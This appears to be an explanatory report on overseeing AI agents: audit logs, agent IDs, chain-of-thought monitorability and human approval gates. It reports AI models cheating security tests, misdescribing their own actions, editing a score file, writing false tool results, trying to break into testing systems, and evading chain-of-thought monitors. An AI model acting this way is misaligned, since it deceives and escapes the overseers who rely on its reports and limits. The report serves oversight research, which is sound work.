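| Result | Bank accepted transfer at 14:03:24, reference P-90417 |
| State after | Balance €56,450; invoice 5518 paid |
| Fingerprint of entry 4,171 | a91e…04c0 |

A week later, the supplier complains that it never received the money. An investigator with only this entry could answer some questions but not others.

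| Question | Can the entry answer it? |
|---|---|
| What did the agent change, and when? | Yes. It sent €4,800 at 14:03, and the bank accepted the transfer. |
| Did it stay within its permissions? | Yes. The amount was under the limit, so the rules required no approval. |
| Who asked for the payment? | Partly. The request came from employee account 118, but someone else may have been using the account. |
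| Where did the account number come from? | Partly. A sub-agent supplied it, but the entry doesn't show where the sub-agent found it. |
| Was the invoice genuine? | No. The investigator has to examine the invoice and ask the supplier. |
| Did hidden text in a document mislead the agent? | No. The investigator needs everything the model read, and even that may not settle the question. |
| Did the agent do anything that the scaffold failed to record? | No. The bank's own log might reveal other transfers. |

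With more detailed entries, people could answer more questions, but logs quickly become too large to read in full. An agent that took 30 actions a minute around the clock would produce 43,200 entries a day, and a person spending ten seconds on each would need 120 hours to read them. Deployers can record only significant actions, or keep summaries and samples, but they may leave out an entry that later matters. They can also use AI systems to search the logs, as investigators did after the Hugging Face incident, but they must then check those systems' work.

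Deployers also have to decide how long to keep logs. Chan and colleagues point out that harm may appear long after an agent has finished running. A user can also start a second agent with the memory of the first, and investigators may then need to combine both logs to understand what happened.

### Detecting changes to the record

The last field in the sample entry helps to show whether anyone has changed the log. A hash function turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different one. If each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, the log forms a chain:

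fingerprint of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is the hash function. If someone changed €4,800 to €480 in entry 4,172, its new fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in entry 4,173. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every fingerprint after it. A person who controlled the whole log could do that in seconds, so the firm should regularly send its latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor. The auditor could later detect changes to anything recorded before then, and would not need to see any payments until there was a reason to check them.

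The chain protects an entry only after the scaffold has written it, so it doesn't show that the entry was true or that the scaffold recorded everything. If an agent can write false tool results into its own record, as METR found in some transcripts from the July incident, the chain will preserve them. The scaffold should therefore write the log without the agent's help, and investigators should compare it with records the agent could not reach, such as the bank's.

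### Following a job across companies

To find out where the account number came from, the investigator needs the sub-agent's records, which may belong to another company. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes that each agent instance's ID link to the agent that created it and to any agents it created. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent starts sub-agents with several deployers. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police might be able to do this by tracing internet addresses, so IDs might only save time.

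The firm could trace its payment in the same way. Entry 4,168 would name the sub-agent and the company that ran it, and that company's log might show the web page that supplied the account number. The investigator could match the two logs only if they contained the same job reference or linked IDs. But the firm can't demand another company's log unless a contract or law gives it that right. Links are also missing when a deployer doesn't issue IDs, or when a user copies the text of one session into a new one by hand.

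Signed requests don't fully solve this problem. Meunier and Major allow several parties to sign the same request, and one signature can cover another. This is evidence that the other signature was present, but not that its owner had delegated any authority.

### The privacy objection

Records that let the firm trace a payment could also let it watch its employees. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox because the logging that makes agents accountable can become surveillance. For example, a hospital must be able to audit a medical agent that could make a catastrophic error, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients.

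The privacy problem grows as people use agents for more of their activities. Chan and colleagues note that information about an agent may then amount to information about its user, and may be easier to collect than information about a person's own activities because it all passes through the deployer. If a shopping agent kept the same ID for months, companies could track its user from site to site, much as they do with cookies. They could also try to influence the agent's recommendations.

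The times and details of an agent's activities may identify users even after their names are removed. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both the detail and the number of records that each party can see. A researcher might get only totals, such as the number of failed payments each month. An auditor might see individual records without names, and a regulator investigating fraud might see names, but only in records it had justified requesting. Deployers can protect the totals with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person. The noise also makes figures for small groups less accurate.

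Regulators already collect more information where more is at stake. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission gathers identifying information about traders above a certain threshold so that it can combine their data across accounts and brokers. Deployers could likewise keep detailed logs of large payments and delete logs of routine payments sooner. A data trust, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the records, would reduce the deployer's power over them.

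These remedies still depend on someone deciding which requests are legitimate, and once a deployer hands over a record, it can't easily stop the recipient from passing it on. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that engineering alone cannot resolve the conflict. The objection is strongest against detailed logs of people's personal agents and weaker against records of the firm's payments, which the firm and its bank would have to keep even if a clerk made the payments.

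### Agents outside any provider's view

Identifiers, monitoring and logs are easiest to arrange when a company runs the agent and can see what it does. But anyone with suitable hardware can download a model, add a scaffold and run an agent privately. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to make these agents more visible. Cloud companies could look for customers running very large numbers of agents and ask them for proof of identifiers or logs. Banks and other services could require an identifier before they let an agent do anything risky.

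Both methods miss some agents. A single agent on a home computer can run without a cloud company, and an agent can use a website's ordinary pages while imitating a person. Websites could ask visitors to prove that they are human, but agents may learn to pass the tests or use forged documents, and honest visitors would lose some privacy.

Such requirements could also concentrate power and data in a few firms. A handful of cloud companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If banks accepted agents only from approved deployers, users might have to accept invasive logging or give up an agent that worked in their language. One proposed remedy is a free, automated service that issues IDs to people who run their own agents. Its model is Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates. The service would make people less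 dependent on large deployers, but criminals could probably get IDs as easily as everyone else.

Another remedy is to require IDs only where the stakes are high. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments for now, such as slower service for agents without IDs. It suggests that any requirements focus on uses such as large financial transactions and contacting people. A hobbyist's agent could then read the news anonymously but might need an ID to transfer €50,000.

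## Does an agent's written reasoning show why it acted?

Suppose the payment agent's activity log shows that it paid the same invoice on Monday and again on Thursday. The agent may have lost its note of the first payment, acted on a forged reminder, or been trying to meet a target for the number of invoices paid. The log could look much the same in all three cases, but the firm would need to repair the agent's memory in the first, block the sender in the second and change the target in the third.

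Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu note in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that agents sometimes produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so users need to review how an agent worked as well as what it produced. For instance, a coding agent can pass a test by writing the expected answer into its code instead of solving the problem.

The chain of thought, which the model writes before it acts, seems to supply the missing reason. Models that misbehave often write down what they are doing. One example in Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, reads "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". This position paper, by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations, gives two reasons why such text can be useful:

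- Necessity: some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed number of layers. Results from the later layers can get back to the earlier ones only through the text that the model writes. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, much as a person needs paper for long division.
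- Propensity: models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could do without it. This is a habit, so it is less dependable.

Developers have also mostly rewarded reasoning models for their final answers, not for how their reasoning looks. The written reasoning may therefore contain intentions that a model has learned to leave out of its answers. But Korbak and colleagues do not claim this written record is complete, since a model can write down harmless steps and carry out others internally.

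### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought can be faithful without being monitorable, and vice versa. It is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's behaviour, and monitorable if a person or program can use it to detect or predict that behaviour.

Suppose the payment agent splits a €6,000 invoice in two to stay under its €5,000 approval limit. Its chain of thought reads, "Two payments of €3,000 will be easier for the supplier to reconcile." This is unfaithful because it omits the limit, which drove the decision. But a monitor can still see that the agent is about to split a payment, and can alert someone before the money is sent. A chain of thought that recorded every real step in a shorthand only the agent understood would be faithful but useless to a monitor.

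Monitorable reasoning is enough for the firm to stop a bad payment, but the firm needs faithful reasoning to find out what to repair afterwards, and faithfulness is harder to establish. The firm could raise the limit to €10,000 in a test copy of the system and run the job again. If the agent now makes a single payment, the limit affected what it did, whatever reason it gave.

Researchers also look for contradictions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when asked the reverse, and write a plausible argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions that nobody had altered to mislead the model. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

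### Hints that models use and do not mention

One common way to test faithfulness is to ask a model a question twice, the second time adding a hint towards one answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models this way and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

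Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is better for safety than the reverse would be, but it is still a poor result for anyone who wants a full account of an answer. However, a model that would have solved a puzzle without the hint has less reason to mention it.

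Other researchers alter the chain of thought itself. They cut it short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, and see whether the final answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the altered text.

Korbak and colleagues caution that such tests typically use simple questions and do not separate reasoning a model has to write down from reasoning it only tends to write down. Results from questions that need little reasoning may be weak evidence about an agent that works for hours.

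### Cheating in security tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers longer tasks. Models had to hack into a simulated computer system, within set rules, to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke the rules or left the permitted area to find a shortcut. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor read each model's full record of reasoning and actions, and AISI checked the monitor against cases that people had identified. Because the monitor can miss some cheating, the results are minimum estimates.

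All five models that AISI tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The article reports a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others.

When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, none reliably acknowledged it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model admitted the action but described it as allowed. AISI thinks this may reflect misunderstanding and does not assume the models meant to deceive anyone.

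Models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their chain of thought, so it was not a reliable guide either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much it writes before each action, rarely produced any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. In other cases, a model wrote that an action might be cheating and then took it anyway. A monitor could have caught those cases.

In one run, a model faced a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside internet service, and the attempt set off a security alert. It did no damage, which AISI attributes to the secure design of its systems.

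### What monitors could detect in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tests monitorability directly by having one model do a task while another, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The tests take three forms:

- In an intervention test, the experimenters change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
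- In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

OpenAI's g-mean² score multiplies the share of real cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that chain-of-thought monitorability is substantially lower in Astra, the company's new flagship model, than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It compares the two models using monitors that read different material.

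| What the monitor reads | Astra's average score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning and actions together | Lower at most lengths |

Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than those that saw only actions. Most of the fall came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes little or nothing. But longer reasoning did not always help. In one set of health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought contained what looked like an independent reason. Yet Astra's final answers in the same test cited the change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

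Astra's better score on actions is also less encouraging than it looks. On one task, it scored higher because it was worse at hiding the confidential figures it had taken, and OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined to hide them.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning text, for example by following an instruction to write it only in lower-case letters. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating material out of the text. Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5.

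When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded, especially at hiding deliberate underperformance on a test. In one experiment, it wrote less after merely learning that a monitor would read its reasoning. But it failed to hide reasoning that it needed: when OpenAI gave it secret maths problems too hard to solve without written working, a monitor that read everything always noticed. This supports the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues, but Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that the length of tasks models can do without it may have grown about tenfold.

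OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings on evasion come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade, but the lower scores in the table come from tests in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. The overview also stresses that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is evidence that Astra behaves better, though it is weaker because Astra is also harder to monitor.

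### How training changes the text

OpenAI does not know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text during training, and it found that this control grew as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continued. A developer can apparently lose monitorability without trying to change the reasoning text.

Korbak and colleagues had anticipated several ways this could happen. If developers reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, the model may leave out steps that a monitor needs. Rewarding polished final answers can have a similar effect, because the same network writes both the answer and the reasoning. Developers who never reward the reasoning may still select for concealment if they use a monitor to find cheating and then repair the training tasks, because the remaining cheating will tend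 to be the kind the monitor missed.

A new design could make written reasoning unnecessary. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass information through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. Fortune (2026) reported that this alarmed several safety experts, mainly because they expected other companies to take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

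Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to repair models whose reasoning text had become less informative. Three kinds of training had caused this: rewards for brevity, pressure to evade a monitor, and training on synthetic documents whose effects carried over into the models' reasoning. They attribute the loss to models learning to write whatever helps them reach a rewarded answer. Information that only a monitor needs can then disappear without making the answers worse.

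In one experiment, researchers trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly. Another AI model graded its chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person could follow them) and coverage (whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These measures come from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), which found high monitorability in several leading models of that time. On a set of difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. Further training to make the reasoning more informative recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

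The repair works by comparing several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model makes four attempts, and one of its answers has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought but almost zero after the other three. The average probability is then 0.2, and the reward for the reasoning is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, before an adjustment for the answer's length. If the answer is equally likely after all four chains of thought, the reward is zero, because the reasoning does not help predict the answer. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to fool a particular one. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing what it does after a given chain of thought, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code.

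In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to cheat on programming tests while hiding the cheating from a monitor. They then tried the repair with and without the penalty.

| Version of the model | Attempts that cheated | Cheating that the monitor caught | Other attempts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the penalty | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
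| Repaired with the penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less often. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cases. The training also rewards text that predicts the answer, even if it doesn't give the true reason. For example, "I will pay this in two halves" predicts a split payment without mentioning the limit. However, Anwar and colleagues report that their method made the reasoning influence the final answer more in models they had not deliberately damaged, so it may also improve faithfulness.

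### Reading a model's activations

If a model does not write down its reasons, researchers can look for traces of them in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a method for doing this, called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a given set of activations makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

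To build the lens, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. For an activation *h*, the lens then computes

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J*h*))

where W is the model's own table for turning final activations into words, "norm" adjusts the scale and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that a person can read. The averaging matters because it picks out ideas that the model could put into words in many contexts, not just the one at hand.

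The researchers then tested whether these words affect the model's reasoning. When they asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared on the list, though neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This kind of experiment is better evidence of a cause than any written explanation, because researchers change the supposed cause and observe the effect.

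Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes how this helped in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared on the list as it typed the false figures. In another test, on a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared on the list at the start of its responses, even on ordinary requests where its output looked normal.

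These words still need interpretation. "Manipulation" can mean deceit or routine handling of data, and the list does not show how its words relate to each other. The lens also works only for ideas that match a single token, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its lists. Most importantly, well-practised behaviour can bypass the part of the model's activity that the lens reads. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, Claude named the wrong language but kept writing fluent Spanish. The lens might also miss a harmful habit that training had made automatic, and the researchers do not claim that their method is sufficient for monitoring.

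So an auditor could use the lens to find runs that deserve a closer look, but not to certify that an agent had no bad intentions. Using the lens also requires access to the model's activations. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download, but a firm that rents a model over the internet usually lacks that access and would have to rely on the provider.

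### Reasoning access or actions alone?

Some evidence favours requiring developers to give monitors and auditors access to an agent's reasoning. OpenAI found that monitors can detect many kinds of severe misbehaviour from actions alone, but cannot tell whether a model did poor work on purpose. Reading the reasoning can also warn them before the agent acts. Outside evaluators do not always have this access. AISI could not study how GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reasoned about cheating, and Apollo Research, which tested Astra, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

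One argument for relying on actions is that innocent-looking reasoning proves little. Suppose 100 of the payment agent's 10,000 runs involve misconduct, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning flags 60 of those runs and 2% of the rest. Of its 258 flags, 23% are correct, so each is well worth checking. But the unflagged runs still include 40 cases of misconduct, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance of misconduct only from 1% to about 0.4%. If the model learned to keep its reasoning clean and the monitor caught only 10 of the 100, the absence of a flag would lower the chance to just 0.9%. A cap on the bank credential works equally well in all these runs, whether or not the monitor flags them.

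Mandatory access could also make the reasoning less reliable as evidence. If users could read every chain of thought, developers would have commercial and legal reasons to train models to write text that looks safe. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. They also warn that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could rule out better ways of making models safe, including some that train the reasoning directly.

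Letting only the provider's monitors and qualified auditors read the reasoning would avoid some of this pressure, but a developer would still want to pass its audits. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers publish monitorability results for each model and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. OpenAI has published such results for Astra and promises not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well. Outsiders could check that promise more easily if the limit were a number.

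*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives very high odds that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will no longer be able to do what it does now. This is one commentator's forecast, but it is a good reason to avoid rules that work only while models reason in readable text. Requirements on actions, such as spending caps and approval gates, should therefore come first, with access to reasoning added where actions reveal too little. For the payment agent, the caps would prevent most of the serious losses. The case for access is much stronger for an agent that does safety research, because deliberately poor work can look exactly like an honest failure.

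## Can people oversee agents effectively?

An approval gate stops a bad payment only if the person at the gate recognises it as bad. Human oversight is people's work of watching an agent, judging what it does and intervening. A clerk who approves the payment agent's larger transfers needs five things to do that work:

- Information: she can see the invoice, the original order and the account number on file. A request that shows only a payee and an amount gives her nothing to compare.
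- Competence: she knows the suppliers well enough to notice that one of them has never asked for payment abroad before.
- Time: she has a couple of minutes to compare the documents before the payment falls due.
- Authority: she can refuse a payment without her manager's permission, even if the refusal delays a delivery.
- A usable means of intervening: her refusal stops the transfer at once, without a call to the IT department.

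A stop button alone does not meet the last requirement. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that a good interface shows people the relevant part of a process, suggests what they could do, and lets them start, finish and undo an intervention quickly. In one of his examples, a self-parking car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree. The driver can pause the car, take over or make it turn earlier, but she also needs to know whether a camera is dirty or the system has misread its image.

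Herrmann does not think people should watch a system constantly. If people routinely have to correct it, its owner should replace or reconfigure it. Too much trust in the system lets serious errors through, while too little creates needless work and makes people and the system perform worse together.

### Four ways to oversee an agent

| Approach | What the person does | Where it works best | What it tends to miss |
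|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Decides before the action takes effect | Rare actions that nobody can undo | Harm that appears only across many actions |
| Watching and interrupting | Follows the run and steps in | Slow work with visible signs of trouble | Anything that happens faster than the person can react |
| Reviewing afterwards | Inspects the results and the log | Work that people can undo, such as edits to code | Harm that is already permanent |
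| Setting limits beforehand | Decides what the agent may do and when it must ask | Long or fast runs | Situations that nobody foresaw |

A deployer can combine these. The firm might cap the payment agent's transfers, require approval for new payees and review the log every Friday.

### How many reviewers do 20 agents need?

Suppose a company runs 20 agents that each make 6 approval requests an hour, and a proper check takes 2 minutes. Reviewing then takes 20 × 6 × 2 = 240 minutes every hour, which is full-time work for four people. They would probably still fall behind, because requests arrive in bursts and they would have no spare time to clear a backlog. Five reviewers would each be busy 80% of the time, which leaves some time to catch up.

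The company can reduce the work in several ways, each of which gives something up.

| Arrangement | Reviewer-minutes an hour | People needed | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every request | 20 × 6 × 2 = 240 | 4 | Most of the labour that the agents save |
| Fewer gates: each agent asks twice an hour | 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 | 1.3 | Any human check on the other four actions |
| Batching: people review ten similar requests together in 8 minutes | 12 × 8 = 96 | 1.6 | Speed, since agents wait for a batch to fill, and some attention to each request |
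| Risk-based routing: software sends the riskiest 10% to people, who spend 6 minutes on each | 12 × 6 = 72 | 1.2 | Human review of anything that the software wrongly rates as safe |

Having software select which requests people review can catch more harm than having people approve every request. Suppose hurried reviewers who see everything catch 40% of the harmful requests. If software instead sends them 90% of the harmful requests, and they have enough time to catch 80% of those, they catch 72% overall. If the software sends them only half of the harmful requests, they catch 40% again, and the company saves labour without improving safety.

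Human review can cost more than running an agent's model. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technologist at the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding about one bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, compared with 20% to 25% for the model's processing. Pan, whose company sells to banks, recommends choosing which actions a person reviews based on customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. By those criteria, a large transfer to a new payee may need review, while document assembly by an agent with tight permissions may not.

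### What developers say they check

Dhanorkar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, published a study in June 2026 of how software developers oversee coding agents. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, for about an hour each. All 17 used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The interviewers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run.

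Developers did much of their oversight before the agent ran. Some wrote detailed instructions or listed files that the agent must never delete, though others kept the default settings. Many planned the work with the agent and split it into small pieces that they could test separately.

The developers rarely watched the agent once it was running. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer said that redirecting an agent mid-task did not get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

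Most of what they described was review afterwards, where they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it did.
- They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, explanations and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject.

An agent can depart from its plan or cheat its tests. Trusting it is riskier still in areas the developer does not know well, because the developer is then least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

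Some developers were much stricter. One reported reading and approving every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. But self-reports can be inaccurate, and the researchers did not examine the code, so the study cannot show how many errors got through. The developers were also experienced, worked at well-resourced companies, and mostly gave agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and expect less experienced users to struggle more.

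### What usage records show

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Newer users let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, and the median turn was about 45 seconds.

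Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving agents' actions to monitoring and intervening. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* offers a less favorable reading, noting that these users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The figures fit both readings, since the intervention rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without interruption.

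Neither reading shows whether users interrupted when they should have. In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic studied, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have attempted harder jobs, and people who keep using a product for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

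Anthropic examined almost a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Oversight therefore seems less common on complex work, where approving each step is also less practical.

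### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless.

To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

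Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop reading them closely. If four reviewers shared the 120 hourly requests from the 20 agents, each would reach 50 requests in less than two hours. However, fatigue cannot explain why five out of six testers approved the command early on. They may have deferred to the machine despite having reason to doubt it, which is called automation bias, or they may not have understood the command. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

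The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers, and some may have been bored. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The experiment is still better evidence of whether people catch errors than the interviews or the approval rate, because the experimenters knew which request was dangerous.

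Users also remove the checks. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A company that relies on users to approve actions may therefore have less oversight than its policy suggests.

### Limits set beforehand

The rules that Baum and colleagues would have a deployer set in advance and revise after each run form what they call a normative agenda. For the payment agent, it would contain:

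- purposes, such as paying genuine invoices on time
- boundaries on its authority, such as the €5,000 limit
- considerations for cases that the rules don't settle, such as the need to treat small suppliers fairly
- triggers for calling a person, such as a changed account number

By inspecting the records afterwards, people can find harm that they would miss when approving actions one at a time. In an example from Baum and colleagues, a research leader's agent declines meetings for reasons that are each sensible, such as a full calendar. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week they lose most of their supervision. The leader may never have written down that students matter more than journalists, because she notices the omission only when she sees the pattern.

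The scheme can fail if the supervisor leaves out something important, the software cannot represent what she wrote, the agent does not follow it, or nobody reads the records. It also takes regular work, which Baum and colleagues say a person will not manage in practice without support. Their account is a philosophical argument, not a test of a working system, and it covers a single supervisor, not several with conflicting wishes. They accept that if nobody can make a high-risk agent overseeable in this way, its deployer should postpone using it.

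### Better questions and better tools

Companies could also ask people about decisions they can contribute to. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. They seem to give plans more thought, although they probably reject many because they prefer another approach, rather than because they have noticed a danger. Approving a plan does not make the agent follow it, so the scaffold should block or query actions outside the plan.

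To help people review an agent's work afterwards, Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest showing each code change with its purpose, the agent's reasoning and proposed tests. Herrmann wants people to be able to test changes to a system on old cases. Before changing the live system, the payment firm could check how many of last year's invoices a €3,000 approval limit would have stopped, and how many of those were forged.

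The agent can also help by recognising when it needs human input. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### AI systems that watch other AI systems

An AI system can review every request without getting tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which rules first let through low-risk actions, such as reading files, and a second model checks the rest. This model judges whether each action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It flags anything doubtful in a quick first pass, then reconsiders those actions in a slower one. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent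 can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

In the experiment with the planted command, a later version of this check blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. In real use, the earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

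A second checker helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of dangerous actions (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. But if they share a blind spot that covers 8% of dangerous actions, at least 8% get past both. Shared errors are likely when the checkers are copies of one model, were trained on similar data or read the same misleading text. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but that agreement means little if both have the same weakness. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of systems with several agents.

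People and AI can miss the same things. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16. Some commands may have been hard for both to recognise.

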